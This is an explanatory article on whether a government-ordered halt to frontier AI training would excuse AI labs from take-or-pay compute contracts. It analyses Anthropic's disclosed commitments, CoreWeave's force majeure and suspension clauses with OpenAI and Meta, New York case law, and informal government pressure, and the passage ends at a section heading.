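# Would a government-ordered AI pause excuse compute purchase obligations?

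## What is a compute purchase obligation, and what would a pause order forbid?

A compute purchase obligation is an AI lab's contractual promise to pay a provider, typically a cloud firm, for a stated quantity of computing capacity over a stated period. Under many of these contracts, the lab owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI buy much of their capacity this way, under contracts that run for years, because companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) need more capacity than they can usually build.

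The sums AI labs had committed to spend on compute grew very large during 2026. That same year, lab executives, state officials and campaigners pressed for legal limits on training new models. If a government orders the labs to stop training, do they still have to pay for the machines they meant to train on? Most of the published contracts are governed by New York law, so the answer depends mainly on how New York courts interpret a promise to pay and how readily they excuse it.

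### How a lab buys compute

Compute is processing capacity on specialised chips in data centres. Anyone can rent a few of these chips by the hour, but a lab that wants tens of thousands in one place on a known date has to reserve them, often before the building is finished. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not be able to pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, which is a precaution against weak demand. A training ban would be a different kind of shock, because customers might want the lab's existing models as much as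 before.

The provider also risks building for one large customer that then leaves. Take-or-pay terms reduce this risk by requiring the lab to pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it takes it, much as buyers of natural gas have long done. The provider still has to deliver. The newsletter writer Sean (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the minimums in Anthropic's largest cloud contracts hold regardless of use, but Anthropic pays only as the provider delivers the capacity. A lab can therefore be bound to a ten-year minimum and owe almost nothing on it yet.

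Some labs and other customers pay in advance. The software and cloud company Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital equipment in the quarter it reported in September 2026, and customers' prepayments covered about $11.4 billion of that, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. In a later dispute, a lab that has prepaid must sue to get its money back, while a lab that pays monthly can withhold payment and wait for the provider to sue.

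A cloud provider commonly has its own creditors, because it rents its data centres and borrows to buy chips. Its lenders advance the money because a lab has promised to pay the provider. In the *2025 Annual Report* of CoreWeave, a listed American company that rents out AI computing capacity, the chief executive describes tying the company's spending directly to long-term contracted demand. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's debt was near $47 billion in November 2026 and that its third-quarter interest bill, $846 million, was four times its operating income. A missed payment by a large lab would therefore quickly affect the provider's lenders.

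Sometimes the chain is shorter. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company. That company buys chips and networking equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom covers part of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stops paying.

The lab's own customers make no comparable promise. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The article draws on the company's S-1, the registration document that US law requires before a public sale of shares.

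### How large the commitments are

Anthropic's commitments are the best documented, because the company had to disclose them when it listed its shares in November 2026. In an amendment of November 10, it reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, substantially all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 30, 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). EconoTimes reported that Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030 and substantially all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News, so it could still pay the next month's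 bill if a pause began.

The total combines promises of very different strength. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reviews each contract in the October filing. The table below follows that review, except for the Google figure, which is the later, higher one Sean took from the amended filing.

| Supplier | Amount | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
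| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Minimum payable regardless of use |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Minimum payable regardless of use |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Minimum payable regardless of use |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Rent on five-year equipment leases |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Ceiling; either side may cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027 |
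| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Ceiling; Nscale bills only for capacity delivered and accepted |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Either side may end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure a building lease in time |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | No fixed dollar commitment |

Anthropic could end up owing SpaceXAI much less than the headline figure. At full delivery, Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month. Once the initial periods have passed, a lab in that position could respond to a pause order by giving 90 days' notice, which would cost roughly $9.3 billion at the full rate. The remaining tens of billions would never fall due, so the lab would not need a legal doctrine to excuse it from paying them. Anthropic has no such right to end its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $276.2 billion.

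Press totals need the same care. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) gives a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, and a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion in potential spending. The first comes from an earlier confidential draft and the second adds maximum amounts to minimum ones, so neither measures what Anthropic must pay unconditionally. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that the company's own total also excludes some spending. When that total was $895.4 billion, in the November 2 amendment, Anthropic estimated a further $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed dollar commitments.

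A letter of intent, in which two companies record a deal they hope to make, is weaker still. It ordinarily obliges neither to buy or supply anything, though it may oblige them to negotiate in good faith. There would therefore be no payment under the letter to excuse if the government ordered a pause, and a count of purchase obligations should exclude announcements of planned data-centre capacity that rest on such letters.

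OpenAI's commitments are harder to measure because it has filed for a share sale only confidentially, so most public information about them comes from the sellers. CoreWeave (2025) announced one contract worth up to $11.9 billion and described the capacity as serving both model training and OpenAI's services to users. That mixed use will matter to any argument that a training ban has defeated the purpose of such a contract.

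The sellers report their contracted future revenue as backlog. Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion in remaining performance obligations across all its customers, using the accounting term for revenue under signed contracts that a company has yet to earn. CNA reported that Oracle expects about half of it to become sales within 36 months. CoreWeave (2026) reported $132.5 billion at the end of September, about double the $66.8 billion it had nine months earlier, and defined the figure as subject to delivery and service availability. Adding these backlogs to the labs' commitments could count the same contract twice, since it can appear in both the buyer's and the seller's books.

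### What a pause order could forbid

A pause order is a binding government act that forbids frontier training, or the supply of compute for it, for a fixed or open-ended period. It could take several forms, and the difference that matters for payment is which party's performance becomes unlawful.

The most discussed form of pause order is a ban on training runs above a compute threshold, which a legislature or regulator would set as the maximum number of arithmetic operations a lab may use to train one model. The provider could still deliver the promised chips, and the lab could still pay for them. The lab may also be able to use the chips freed from training to serve customers and, depending on the threshold, run smaller experiments. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as a single shared resource across all workloads and that customer demand exceeds its supply, according to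 Tom's Hardware. On those facts, a ban would disrupt the lab's training plans more than it would leave chips idle, at least while the shortage lasted.

A government might instead order providers not to supply compute for such runs. The provider would then be the party legally barred from doing part of what it promised. The lab may still use the same machines to answer its customers' queries, so the two sides would have to argue over whether the provider had failed to deliver or the lab had merely lost one use of what it received. The provider would also need some way to tell what the lab was running.

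The least targeted pause order would shut down whole sites. The lab would then receive no compute for training or anything else, and a provider whose revenue depends on the service being available would have trouble charging the lab.

Finally, a licence requirement makes training unlawful until a regulator permits it, which is effectively a pause for any lab still waiting for its licence. The lab's own conduct also matters here, because a lab that fails to get a licence due to poor security has a much weaker claim that an outside event stopped it than a lab subject to a general ban.

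### What governments had ordered by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have ordered a general halt to frontier training. This is based on the absence of press reports, and a national-security order to a single company might never be reported.

New York's register of AI developers was the closest thing to a licensing rule. It opened in November, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must sign up by January 1, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). These duties do not require developers to get the state's permission before a training run. The main federal instrument was a voluntary accord between the White House and the largest AI companies. Officials met the signatories on December 3, and the dates they set were for external auditors,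 board committees and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Proposals went much further. On November 16, California's Government Operations Agency published a report recommending that state officials gain the power to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect immediately, pending court review, and officials would have to lift it once the danger had passed. California has no such power today, and the recommendations need legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Because such an order would target a model, it could stop a lab from serving customers, which a training ban would not do.

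*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER ACT in Congress, with a federal floor for AI legislation and a new category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve their own successors. A court could also order a halt. According to EconoTimes, California nonprofits have asked a court to bar companies in five developer groups from developing or deploying more capable systems, and an injunction in those terms would effectively be a pause order.

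On November 30, Amodei set out principles for a federal law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported both proposals and Anthropic's voluntary decision to delay its next large training run by at least six weeks.

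### Four legal terms

Lawyers would use four ideas after a pause order. The first two are terms the parties write into the contract, and the other two are general law that courts apply.

A force majeure clause excuses a party when a listed event beyond its control, such as war, flood or an act of government, stops it from performing. Many of these clauses contain a payment carve-out, which excludes payment obligations from the excuse.

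A change-in-law clause adjusts the price, the timetable or the parties' duties when the law changes after signing. It usually keeps the contract in force on new terms, whereas a regulatory-termination clause lets a party end it.

Impracticability, the American successor to the doctrine of impossibility, excuses a party from a duty when an unexpected event makes performing it unlawful or extremely burdensome. Both sides must have assumed when they signed that the event would not happen, and the party seeking the excuse must not have caused it.

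Frustration of purpose excuses a party that can still perform its side of a contract when the other side's performance has become almost worthless to it. A lab under a training ban is a natural party to claim this defense, because the ban does not stop it from paying for compute but takes away much of what it was paying for.

### An invented example

Suppose a lab owes a provider $10 billion a year for five years on take-or-pay terms. It uses 60% of the capacity for training and experiments and 40% for serving customers. The provider pays $6.5 billion a year in fixed debt service and rent, which leaves $3.5 billion for electricity, staff, tax and profit. The government then bans training, including the experiments, for twelve months. The companies and figures are made up.

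The proportions are plausible, though they may understate how much of the lab's capacity a ban would idle. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so a real training ban could idle more than 60% of a lab's capacity. For CoreWeave, a compute provider, interest equaled about 23% of third-quarter revenue, before any rent or repayment of principal.

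If the contract holds in full, the lab pays $10 billion for the year, including $6 billion for capacity it can no longer use as planned. If a court excuses the whole payment, the provider must find $6.5 billion elsewhere for debt service and rent, and the lab pays nothing for the 40% of capacity it still uses, which would be hard to justify. If the court excuses only the training share, the lab pays $4 billion, leaving the provider $2.5 billion short of its debt service and rent before it buys any electricity. Reselling the idle capacity would narrow that gap if other buyers wanted it at the time and could lawfully use it.

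## What do signed compute contracts say about a government halt?

In the invented example, the lab owed $10 billion, $4 billion or nothing for the year of the ban, depending on what a court excused. A New York court would begin with the contract. One such contract, CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, is on file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of listed companies. The two chief executives signed it on May 7 and 8, 2025. CoreWeave blacked out some terms before filing it, including the caps on liability and several deadlines, but left the clauses on government action almost complete.

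A master agreement sets the general terms for a series of purchases, and separate order forms set the details of each one. Clause 6(a) makes OpenAI's order forms confidential, and clause 13(e) gives them priority over the master agreement wherever the two conflict. An order form could therefore contain its own rule for a training ban without outsiders knowing. If no order form has such a rule, the master agreement applies.

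### What OpenAI agreed with CoreWeave

The force majeure clause, 13(c), begins by excusing both companies from liability for a failure or delay that results from a listed event. The list includes war, pandemics, power outages and "government actions or restrictions", and a pause order easily fits the last item. The event must also be beyond the party's reasonable control, not due to its own negligence, and not something it could reasonably circumvent. A party that stops performing must notify the other within 24 hours, limit the other's losses, and keep performing whatever it still can.

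Clause 13(c) opens by excluding "either party's payment obligations under this Agreement and/or any Order Form", which are most of what a lab would want excused. The exclusion applies whatever the event, so if a government forbade OpenAI to train, the clause would not excuse OpenAI from paying.

Under a separate rule in the same clause, OpenAI owes nothing for services that CoreWeave fails to perform because of the event, and payment resumes only when CoreWeave has fully restored them. The carve-out stops OpenAI from using its own troubles as an excuse. OpenAI must still pay for services that CoreWeave performs "in whole or in part", a phrase that is hard to apply if a ban affects only some uses of a machine.

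If a failure or delay due to force majeure lasts 30 consecutive days, clause 13(c) also allows OpenAI to terminate the affected order form and recover any prepaid fees that CoreWeave has not yet applied to services performed.

Clause 2(d) lets CoreWeave suspend service to obey a court injunction or law-enforcement order that expressly requires it to, or a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave. CoreWeave may also suspend service for agreed outages and force majeure. OpenAI's fees stop during a suspension, unless a regulator or court required the suspension solely because OpenAI breached the agreement. Clause 3(c) requires OpenAI to obey the law, so OpenAI might have to keep paying if it provoked a shutdown by training illegally.

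A ban that Congress enacted directly might not count as a regulator's "demand". CoreWeave could rely on the force majeure ground instead, since a statute is a government restriction, and the fee would stop under either ground.

Three other clauses limit what a lab can do with idle capacity or an unwelcome invoice:

- Clause 2(a) lets OpenAI use the machines for its own business, which includes serving its customers. It could move them from training to answering queries.
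- Clause 3(c) forbids it to rent or resell the service to third parties unless CoreWeave agrees. OpenAI could not sublet idle servers to a pharmaceutical company on its own initiative.
- Clause 11(a) bars OpenAI from withholding fees or setting them off against money it believes CoreWeave owes. CoreWeave's right to suspend for nonpayment, however, covers only fees that OpenAI does not dispute in good faith. A lab with an arguable case could contest a bill without losing the machines at once.

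### Why it matters whom the order binds

Suppose the lab in the example, which uses 60% of its capacity for training, signed these terms before the twelve-month ban.

If the order binds only the lab, the provider can still deliver every machine and must do so, because clause 2(d) does not let it suspend over an order addressed to someone else. The provider could not terminate even if the lab defied the ban, because clause 9(c) limits its remedy for unlawful use to an indemnity, a promise by the lab to cover certain losses. The provider therefore delivers everything, and the lab pays the full $10 billion.

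If the order barred the provider from supplying the lab at all, perhaps because the government had closed the site, the lab would pay nothing while it received no compute. After 30 days, it could also terminate the contract. If the contract had four years to run after the ban, termination would release the lab from another $40 billion. The lab might prefer to keep the contract, since capacity could be scarce when the ban ended, but only the lab could make that choice. The provider would still owe its lenders and landlords $6.5 billion for the year.

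An order that bars the provider from supplying *training* is harder to apply, because the contract defines the service as "bare metal infrastructure", meaning servers on which the customer runs its own software. CoreWeave also has little way of knowing what that software does. Clause 4 prohibits it from accessing OpenAI's data unless the law or a binding demand requires it to, and limits its monitoring to operational measures such as uptime and capacity utilization.

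The provider could comply by switching off the machines the lab used for training. It would then fail to perform 60% of the service, the fee would fall to $4 billion, and after 30 days the lab could terminate the whole affected order form, including the service still being provided. If the provider instead left everything running and got the lab's written promise not to train, it would have delivered all the servers it promised and could bill $10 billion.

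The contract wording gives a provider reason to leave its machines on if the regulator will accept that. Force majeure covers only events that a party cannot reasonably circumvent, and the party must keep performing as far as it can. A provider that shut down 60% of its servers when a signed undertaking would have satisfied the regulator might be in breach.

The regulator might instead make the provider limit the network links between servers, which would hamper very large training runs but leave the machines useful for customers. Ordinarily CoreWeave needs OpenAI's consent to change an agreed technical specification. CoreWeave could argue that it had still performed the service "in part" and was therefore owed the whole fee. OpenAI could answer that the same sentence cancels fees for services not performed, so it should pay only for the part it received. OpenAI's reading is better because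 it gives effect to both halves of the sentence. Under that reading, the parties would still have to price a server with a slower network, and the master agreement has no evident formula for that.

| Order | What the provider delivers | Lab's fee for the year | Lab's right to terminate after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab may not train | All machines | $10 billion | Probably none |
| Provider may not supply the lab | No machines | $0 | Yes |
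| Provider may not supply training and switches machines off | 40% of machines | $4 billion | Yes |
| Provider may not supply training but accepts the lab's promise | All machines | $10 billion | Probably none |

All four versions stop the same training for the same twelve months, yet the lab's bill varies by $10 billion. A law worded "no developer shall train" leaves the loss with the labs, while "no provider shall supply" moves much of it to the cloud companies and their lenders. Both industries would therefore have good reason to lobby over which party the law restricts.

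A statute might forbid labs to train and providers to supply compute for training. The provider would then have little support in clause 13(c) for arguing that the lab lost nothing when the servers became unavailable because the lab could not lawfully have trained on them anyway. The fee depends on whether CoreWeave failed to perform because of the event, and the customer does not have to show that it would otherwise have used the machines.

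### How New York courts read force majeure clauses

Clause 13(b) selects New York law and the courts of New York County (Manhattan). The parties also waived jury trial, so a judge would decide any dispute that went to trial.

The leading case is *Kel Kim v. Central Markets*, which New York's highest court decided in 1987. Kel Kim rented a building for a roller-skating rink under a lease that required a set amount of liability insurance. During a nationwide shortage of such insurance, Kel Kim's insurer declined to renew its policy, and Kel Kim could not find enough coverage elsewhere. The lease excused delays due to labor disputes, restrictive laws, war, bad weather and "other similar causes" beyond a party's control. The court refused to excuse Kel Kim because an inability to buy insurance was not on the list and was not similar enough to the listed events.

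Under the court's rule, a force majeure clause ordinarily excuses a party only if it specifically includes the event that actually prevents that party's performance. Clause 13(c) names government restrictions, so OpenAI could show that the clause includes the event. But OpenAI promised to pay CoreWeave, and even without a payment carve-out, a lab with cash in the bank would struggle to show that a training ban had prevented it from paying.

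A claim based on a government shutdown can still succeed under New York's narrow approach. In *JN Contemporary Art v. Phillips* (2022), the auction house Phillips had guaranteed a seller $5 million for a painting due to go on sale in New York in May 2020. Because of the pandemic and the state's closure orders, Phillips postponed the auction. It then terminated the deal under a clause covering postponement for circumstances beyond either side's reasonable control. The clause listed examples such as natural disaster, war and general strikes, but not pandemics or government orders. The federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, held that the pandemic and the restrictions were the same kind of event as those examples and upheld the termination.

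The comparison with that case helps providers more than labs, though a lab would want to cite it. The closure orders stopped the auction itself, and the contract expressly let Phillips terminate if the auction was postponed. In a compute contract, the equivalent event is an order that stops the provider from supplying servers. A lab would need a clause that let it terminate if its training run was postponed, and the OpenAI master agreement contains no such express right.

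*Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, applies these principles to data centers. It stresses that the party claiming force majeure bears the heavy burden of proving every element. It also separates whether a qualifying event happened from what relief follows. For instance, a clause may recognize the event but only extend a deadline, or suspend some duties but not the duty to pay. That distinction explains most of the OpenAI result, in which a pause order qualifies as force majeure but the lab still owes the fee for machines it receives.

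A claim that otherwise looks sound can fail on causation. Quinn Emanuel gives the example of a contractor that was already 60 days behind when a tariff took effect. The contractor would have difficulty blaming the tariff for the whole delay. A provider whose data center was already late before the pause would face the same objection if it asked for more time.

Courts may also ask whether the party could have performed another way. In *J.P. Morgan Ventures*, which the memorandum discusses, energy sellers had promised to buy and schedule power through the Texas grid. Their own wind farms could not generate power, but the contract did not limit them to those farms, so they were not excused from getting it elsewhere. If California ordered a halt at sites in the state, a provider with spare servers in Texas might have to offer them, unless the order form tied the lab's capacity to a particular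 building.

Courts generally enforce a contract's deadline for giving notice of force majeure. The OpenAI agreement allows only 24 hours, so a company that waited for its lawyers to finish analyzing a new statute could miss the deadline. Claiming too much is also risky. Quinn Emanuel warns that if the force majeure claim fails, a court may treat the notice as a repudiation, an advance refusal to perform. The other side may then be able to demand assurance of future performance or even terminate. A lab that announced it would stop paying because of a pause could therefore breach the contract before the first invoice fell due. It would be safer for the lab to keep paying and send a notice that identifies the order, states which duties it affects, and reserves the lab's rights.

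Some financing documents and leases in the same project may choose Delaware law. According to Quinn Emanuel, Delaware courts have been more willing to enforce broad catch-all language between sophisticated companies. This could help a party whose clause doesn't mention government action. It would help a lab much less if its clause excludes payment obligations, because a court that enforces broad wording as written would probably enforce the exclusion as written too.

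Two related disputes depend on more than this wording. The catch-all in clause 13(c) refers to "any other similar unforeseeable event", so the parties could dispute whether a pause was foreseeable. A force majeure clause may also prevent a party from relying on general doctrines such as impracticability.

### Could the lab terminate because it cannot train?

If the lab cannot avoid the monthly fee, it might try to end the contract. Its best textual argument comes from the termination sentence in clause 13(c), which applies when "any failure or delay caused by a Force Majeure Event" lasts 30 days. The wording does not expressly require the failure to be CoreWeave's.

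The lab would argue that the clause covers failures by either side, because it opens by providing that "neither Party" is liable. A training ban is a government restriction that would make the lab fail at what it bought the servers to do, and after a month that failure would have lasted long enough to allow termination. The lab would add that the payment carve-out doesn't prevent termination, because it appears in the sentence about liability and does not mention termination. If the lab won, it would escape the rest of the order form, which in the example means tens of billions of dollars.

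The difficulty is that a "failure" in the clause's first sentence is something for which a party would otherwise be liable to the other, so it must be a failure to do something the party promised. Clause 2(a) gives OpenAI a right to use the servers, but the master agreement contains no promise to use them for training or anything else. Not using them is therefore not a failure in this sense.

Other parts of the agreement support this reading. The clause provides for a refund of prepaid fees that CoreWeave has not applied to services it performed, as one would expect if the provider had stopped delivering. Under Clause 10, the customer cannot refuse services during the transition after a termination in order to avoid fees. OpenAI could reply that because the parties wrote this rule only for the transition, they meant something different for the main term. That argument seems weak, because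 it would let the customer avoid reserved fees by leaving the machines idle, which take-or-pay terms exist to prevent.

The lab certainly has a duty to pay, so it might next stop paying, wait 30 days, and claim that the ban had caused a continuing failure to perform that duty. This argument is weaker, because a ban on training does not prevent the lab from paying. Quinn Emanuel notes that courts may not accept liquidity problems as force majeure unless the contract assigns that risk. The argument would also let a customer turn its own default into a right to leave the contract.

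A New York judge would probably reject both versions. The first could be much stronger if an order form required the lab to do something that a ban prevented, such as installing equipment for a training cluster by a certain date. The first version may also help the lab negotiate a settlement, because the sentence is loosely drafted, the sums are very large, and a provider might offer a discount rather than risk losing the whole order.

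### The narrower clause in Meta's contract

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, leaves almost no room for the termination argument. Its force majeure clause, 15(b), begins "CoreWeave will not be liable" and gives Meta no corresponding protection. The listed events include "acts of government", but the clause covers only CoreWeave's failures, so Meta could hardly claim that its own inability to train was covered. New York law governs this agreement too.

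If a government order stops CoreWeave from delivering, Meta may terminate the contract and recover its prepaid fees after a period that CoreWeave redacted from the public copy. Meta is also exempt from fees for services not performed, but only once the event has lasted for a second redacted period. The public text doesn't make clear whether the exemption then covers fees from the first day. If the second period were 30 days and the exemption did not cover those days, a customer paying $10 billion a year would owe about $820 million for services it did not receive. OpenAI's agreement has no such waiting period.

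OpenAI's suspension clause is also more favorable to the customer than Meta's. CoreWeave may limit Meta's service in response to a government order "without incurring obligation or liability", and the suspension clause does not itself cancel any fees, so Meta would have to rely on the force majeure clause for that. OpenAI's contract, signed 17 months later, cancels fees automatically and requires CoreWeave to use best efforts to restore the service.

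Under the Meta agreement, if CoreWeave terminates because of Meta's uncured breach, Meta owes all the remaining fees for the full term of every order form, less whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the servers or moving them to other customers. In the example, a lab that stopped paying with five years left would face a claim for $50 billion before any deduction. The corresponding sum in OpenAI's agreement is redacted, but CoreWeave must use best efforts to find other customers. Under either set of terms, refusing to pay in response to a training ban is far riskier for a lab than paying and seeking a refund.

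### Other contracts, and what remains private

Companies have disclosed parts of several other large compute deals, usually because investors needed to know when the customer could end the contract. The chipmaker Cerebras (2026) told investors in its share-offering prospectus that OpenAI can end part or all of their agreement, worth more than $20 billion, if Cerebras delivers capacity late or falls far enough short of its promised service levels. An order that stopped Cerebras from delivering could trigger that right, unless a force majeure clause extended the deadlines.

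OpenAI lent Cerebras $1.0 billion under the same agreement. If the agreement ends for any reason other than OpenAI's own uncured material breach, Cerebras may have to repay the outstanding balance immediately, with interest. If a supply ban led to termination, Cerebras could therefore have to repay the loan as well as lose future sales.

A training ban addressed to OpenAI would probably not affect this contract. In announcing the deal, OpenAI (2026) described the 750 megawatts of capacity as a way to make its AI respond faster. That is inference (running finished models for users), which a training ban would not forbid.

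Microsoft is the buyer in two comparable deals. In one, it agreed to take capacity worth at least $17.4 billion through 2031 from Nebius, an Amsterdam-based provider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nebius Soars 53% as Microsoft Deal Validates Russian Breakup* (2025). Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported from the company's filing that Microsoft may terminate if Nebius misses certain delivery dates. Like OpenAI's right to exit the Cerebras agreement, this right depends on what the provider delivers, so it does not help a customer that receives its servers on time but then cannot lawfully train on them.

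The second deal is a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with the data center company IREN. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity*, Microsoft prepays 20% of each tranche, and IREN credits the prepayment only after month 24. The total prepayment equals roughly a year's fees, since IREN expects about $1.94 billion in annual revenue once all the capacity is running. If a halt ended such a contract in its second year, the buyer would have prepaid about a year's fees without yet receiving credit for them. The contract's refund terms would then matter as much as whether the halt excused the buyer's purchase obligations.

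The large cloud companies also publish standard terms for customers who do not negotiate their own. In 2025, Microsoft's and Oracle's terms both listed government action as force majeure but did not excuse the customer from paying. Oracle's let either side cancel affected orders if the event lasted more than 30 days. Amazon's terms did not excuse payment either. Google's general clause did not single out payment, but the event still had to cause the failure to perform, so a lab would face the same problem as in *Kel Kim*. A lab committing tens of billions of dollars negotiates its own contract, so these terms mainly show where a provider's lawyers would start.

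The negotiated versions are mostly not public. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon and its order forms with CoreWeave do not appear to be public in full. Press accounts of Anthropic's share-sale filing give its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft but quote no force majeure clause from those contracts. The contracts might exclude payment from force majeure relief, as is ordinary, or they might let Anthropic suspend its minimums during a training ban, and the dollar totals would be the same either way.

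## What if the pause was voluntary, foreseen or requested by the lab?

The four orders compared under OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave were all binding, and the lab had done nothing to cause them. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI chose to hold back training, OpenAI limited a release because officials asked it to, and Anthropic switched off two models for everyone after an order that covered only foreign nationals. In cases like these, a provider seeking payment could argue that no government had ordered the halt, that the lab had helped cause it, or that the lab had foreseen it when it signed the contract.

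Even if a lab defeated all these arguments, a payment carve-out could still require it to pay. The arguments matter most for rights that a contract ties to government action, such as termination or a refund, and for contracts with no clause on the subject, where the lab must rely on general law. A provider that stops supplying compute must also answer them.

### How much pressure counts as an order

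During the Vietnam War, US officials wanted aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers to fill military orders first. The formal way to require this was a priority rating under the Defense Production Act of 1950, but airliners had the same general rating as military aircraft. When the Defense Department tried to remove the airliners' rating, the industry objected, and the two sides agreed informally that airliners would keep the rating and manufacturers would put particular military orders first when officials asked. Douglas's suppliers went along with this, and Douglas delivered 90 jets to Eastern Air Lines a total of 7,426 days late. Eastern won a judgment of about $24.6 million after the trial judge told the jury that only formal government orders could excuse the delays.

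In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that judgment and ordered a new trial. The contracts excused delay due to "any act of government", and the court held that informal pressure could qualify if real compulsion lay behind it. Officials had told companies that resistance would bring a formal directive. One official letter had called the arrangement a "voluntary agreement", but the label did not change the result. The head of a landing-gear supplier testified that his company put the military first even though serving Douglas first was in its economic interest. McDonnell Douglas still had to show that the pressure, and not its own mismanagement, had caused the delays.

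The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied the same idea to even more awkward facts in *Harriscom Svenska, AB v. Harris Corporation* (1993). RF Systems, a division of Harris, made a radio in Rochester, New York, that the Swedish company Harriscom sold in Iran. In December 1985, customs officials detained a shipment of spare parts worth $663,869, and the State Department began deciding whether the radio belonged on its list of controlled military products. After more than six months of talks, RF Systems agreed to "voluntarily withdraw" from further sales to Iran. In exchange, the government kept the radio off the list and let RF Systems fill three of Harriscom's eight outstanding orders.

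Harriscom sued over the other five orders, relying on the word "voluntarily", and lost without a trial. The evidence showed that the government would not have allowed the sales. RF Systems had complied in good faith with the government's informal requirements, which excused it under both New York's commercial code and contract clauses that listed "governmental interference".

On this reasoning, a lab that postponed a training run to get the Commerce Department to lift export controls could have a good case for being excused, even if its press release called the delay voluntary. It would have to show that officials wanted the training stopped. If officials had demanded only better security, and the lab chose to pause while improving it, the lab would have trouble attributing the pause to them.

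Both decisions excused sellers from delivering goods, and neither held that official pressure excuses a buyer from paying. In *Harriscom*, RF Systems kept a $150,000 deposit that a related contract described as non-refundable, so a lab that has prepaid may not get its money back.

In both cases, the officials also had the power to compel what they were asking for. A federal official's power over training itself is less clear. Export law mainly concerns transfers of technology abroad or to foreign nationals, so it is poorly suited to stopping American staff from training a model in Texas. A phone call asking a lab to stop might therefore lack the threat that made the Vietnam-era requests coercive, unless the official could threaten something else, such as blocking the lab from selling its models abroad.

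| Government involvement | Example | Would a court treat the halt as government action? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A congressional ban on large training runs (none so far) | Yes |
| Agency order | The June 2026 letter to Anthropic | Yes, for what the order forbids and what compliance reasonably requires |
| Licence condition | A licence that permits only some training runs | Yes, but the lab's choices under the licence may count against it |
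| Informal pressure | OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 | Possibly, if officials could have compelled it |
| Voluntary accord | The White House accord of September 2026 | Probably not |
| The lab's own decision | Anthropic's delay of its next large training run | No |

The White House accord is weak evidence of compulsion because none of its known commitments stops a training run. The lab would also have to overcome Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models in June and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an account of that summer by the law firm Spencer Fane.

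OpenAI could make a better argument about GPT-5.6, which, according to Spencer Fane, it released only to approved customers after a government request. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) dates the announcement of a limited release to June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models without asking. OpenAI could argue that it knew refusing might lead to similar restrictions. But officials had asked it only to limit a release, so it was still free to train models.

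A lab that chooses to pause has the weakest case for being excused. The Supreme Court once excused a company that acted before any government did. In *The Kronprinzessin Cecilie* (1917), a German liner turned back to port shortly before the First World War began, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes saw no reason to hold the owner liable for anticipating the war by a day. A lab that pauses because it expects a ban cannot make the same argument if Congress acts a year later or never. If the lab in the invented example voluntarily stopped all training and experiments for six weeks, about $690 million of capacity would sit idle, and the lab would owe the full fee.

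### What the June order required and what Anthropic chose

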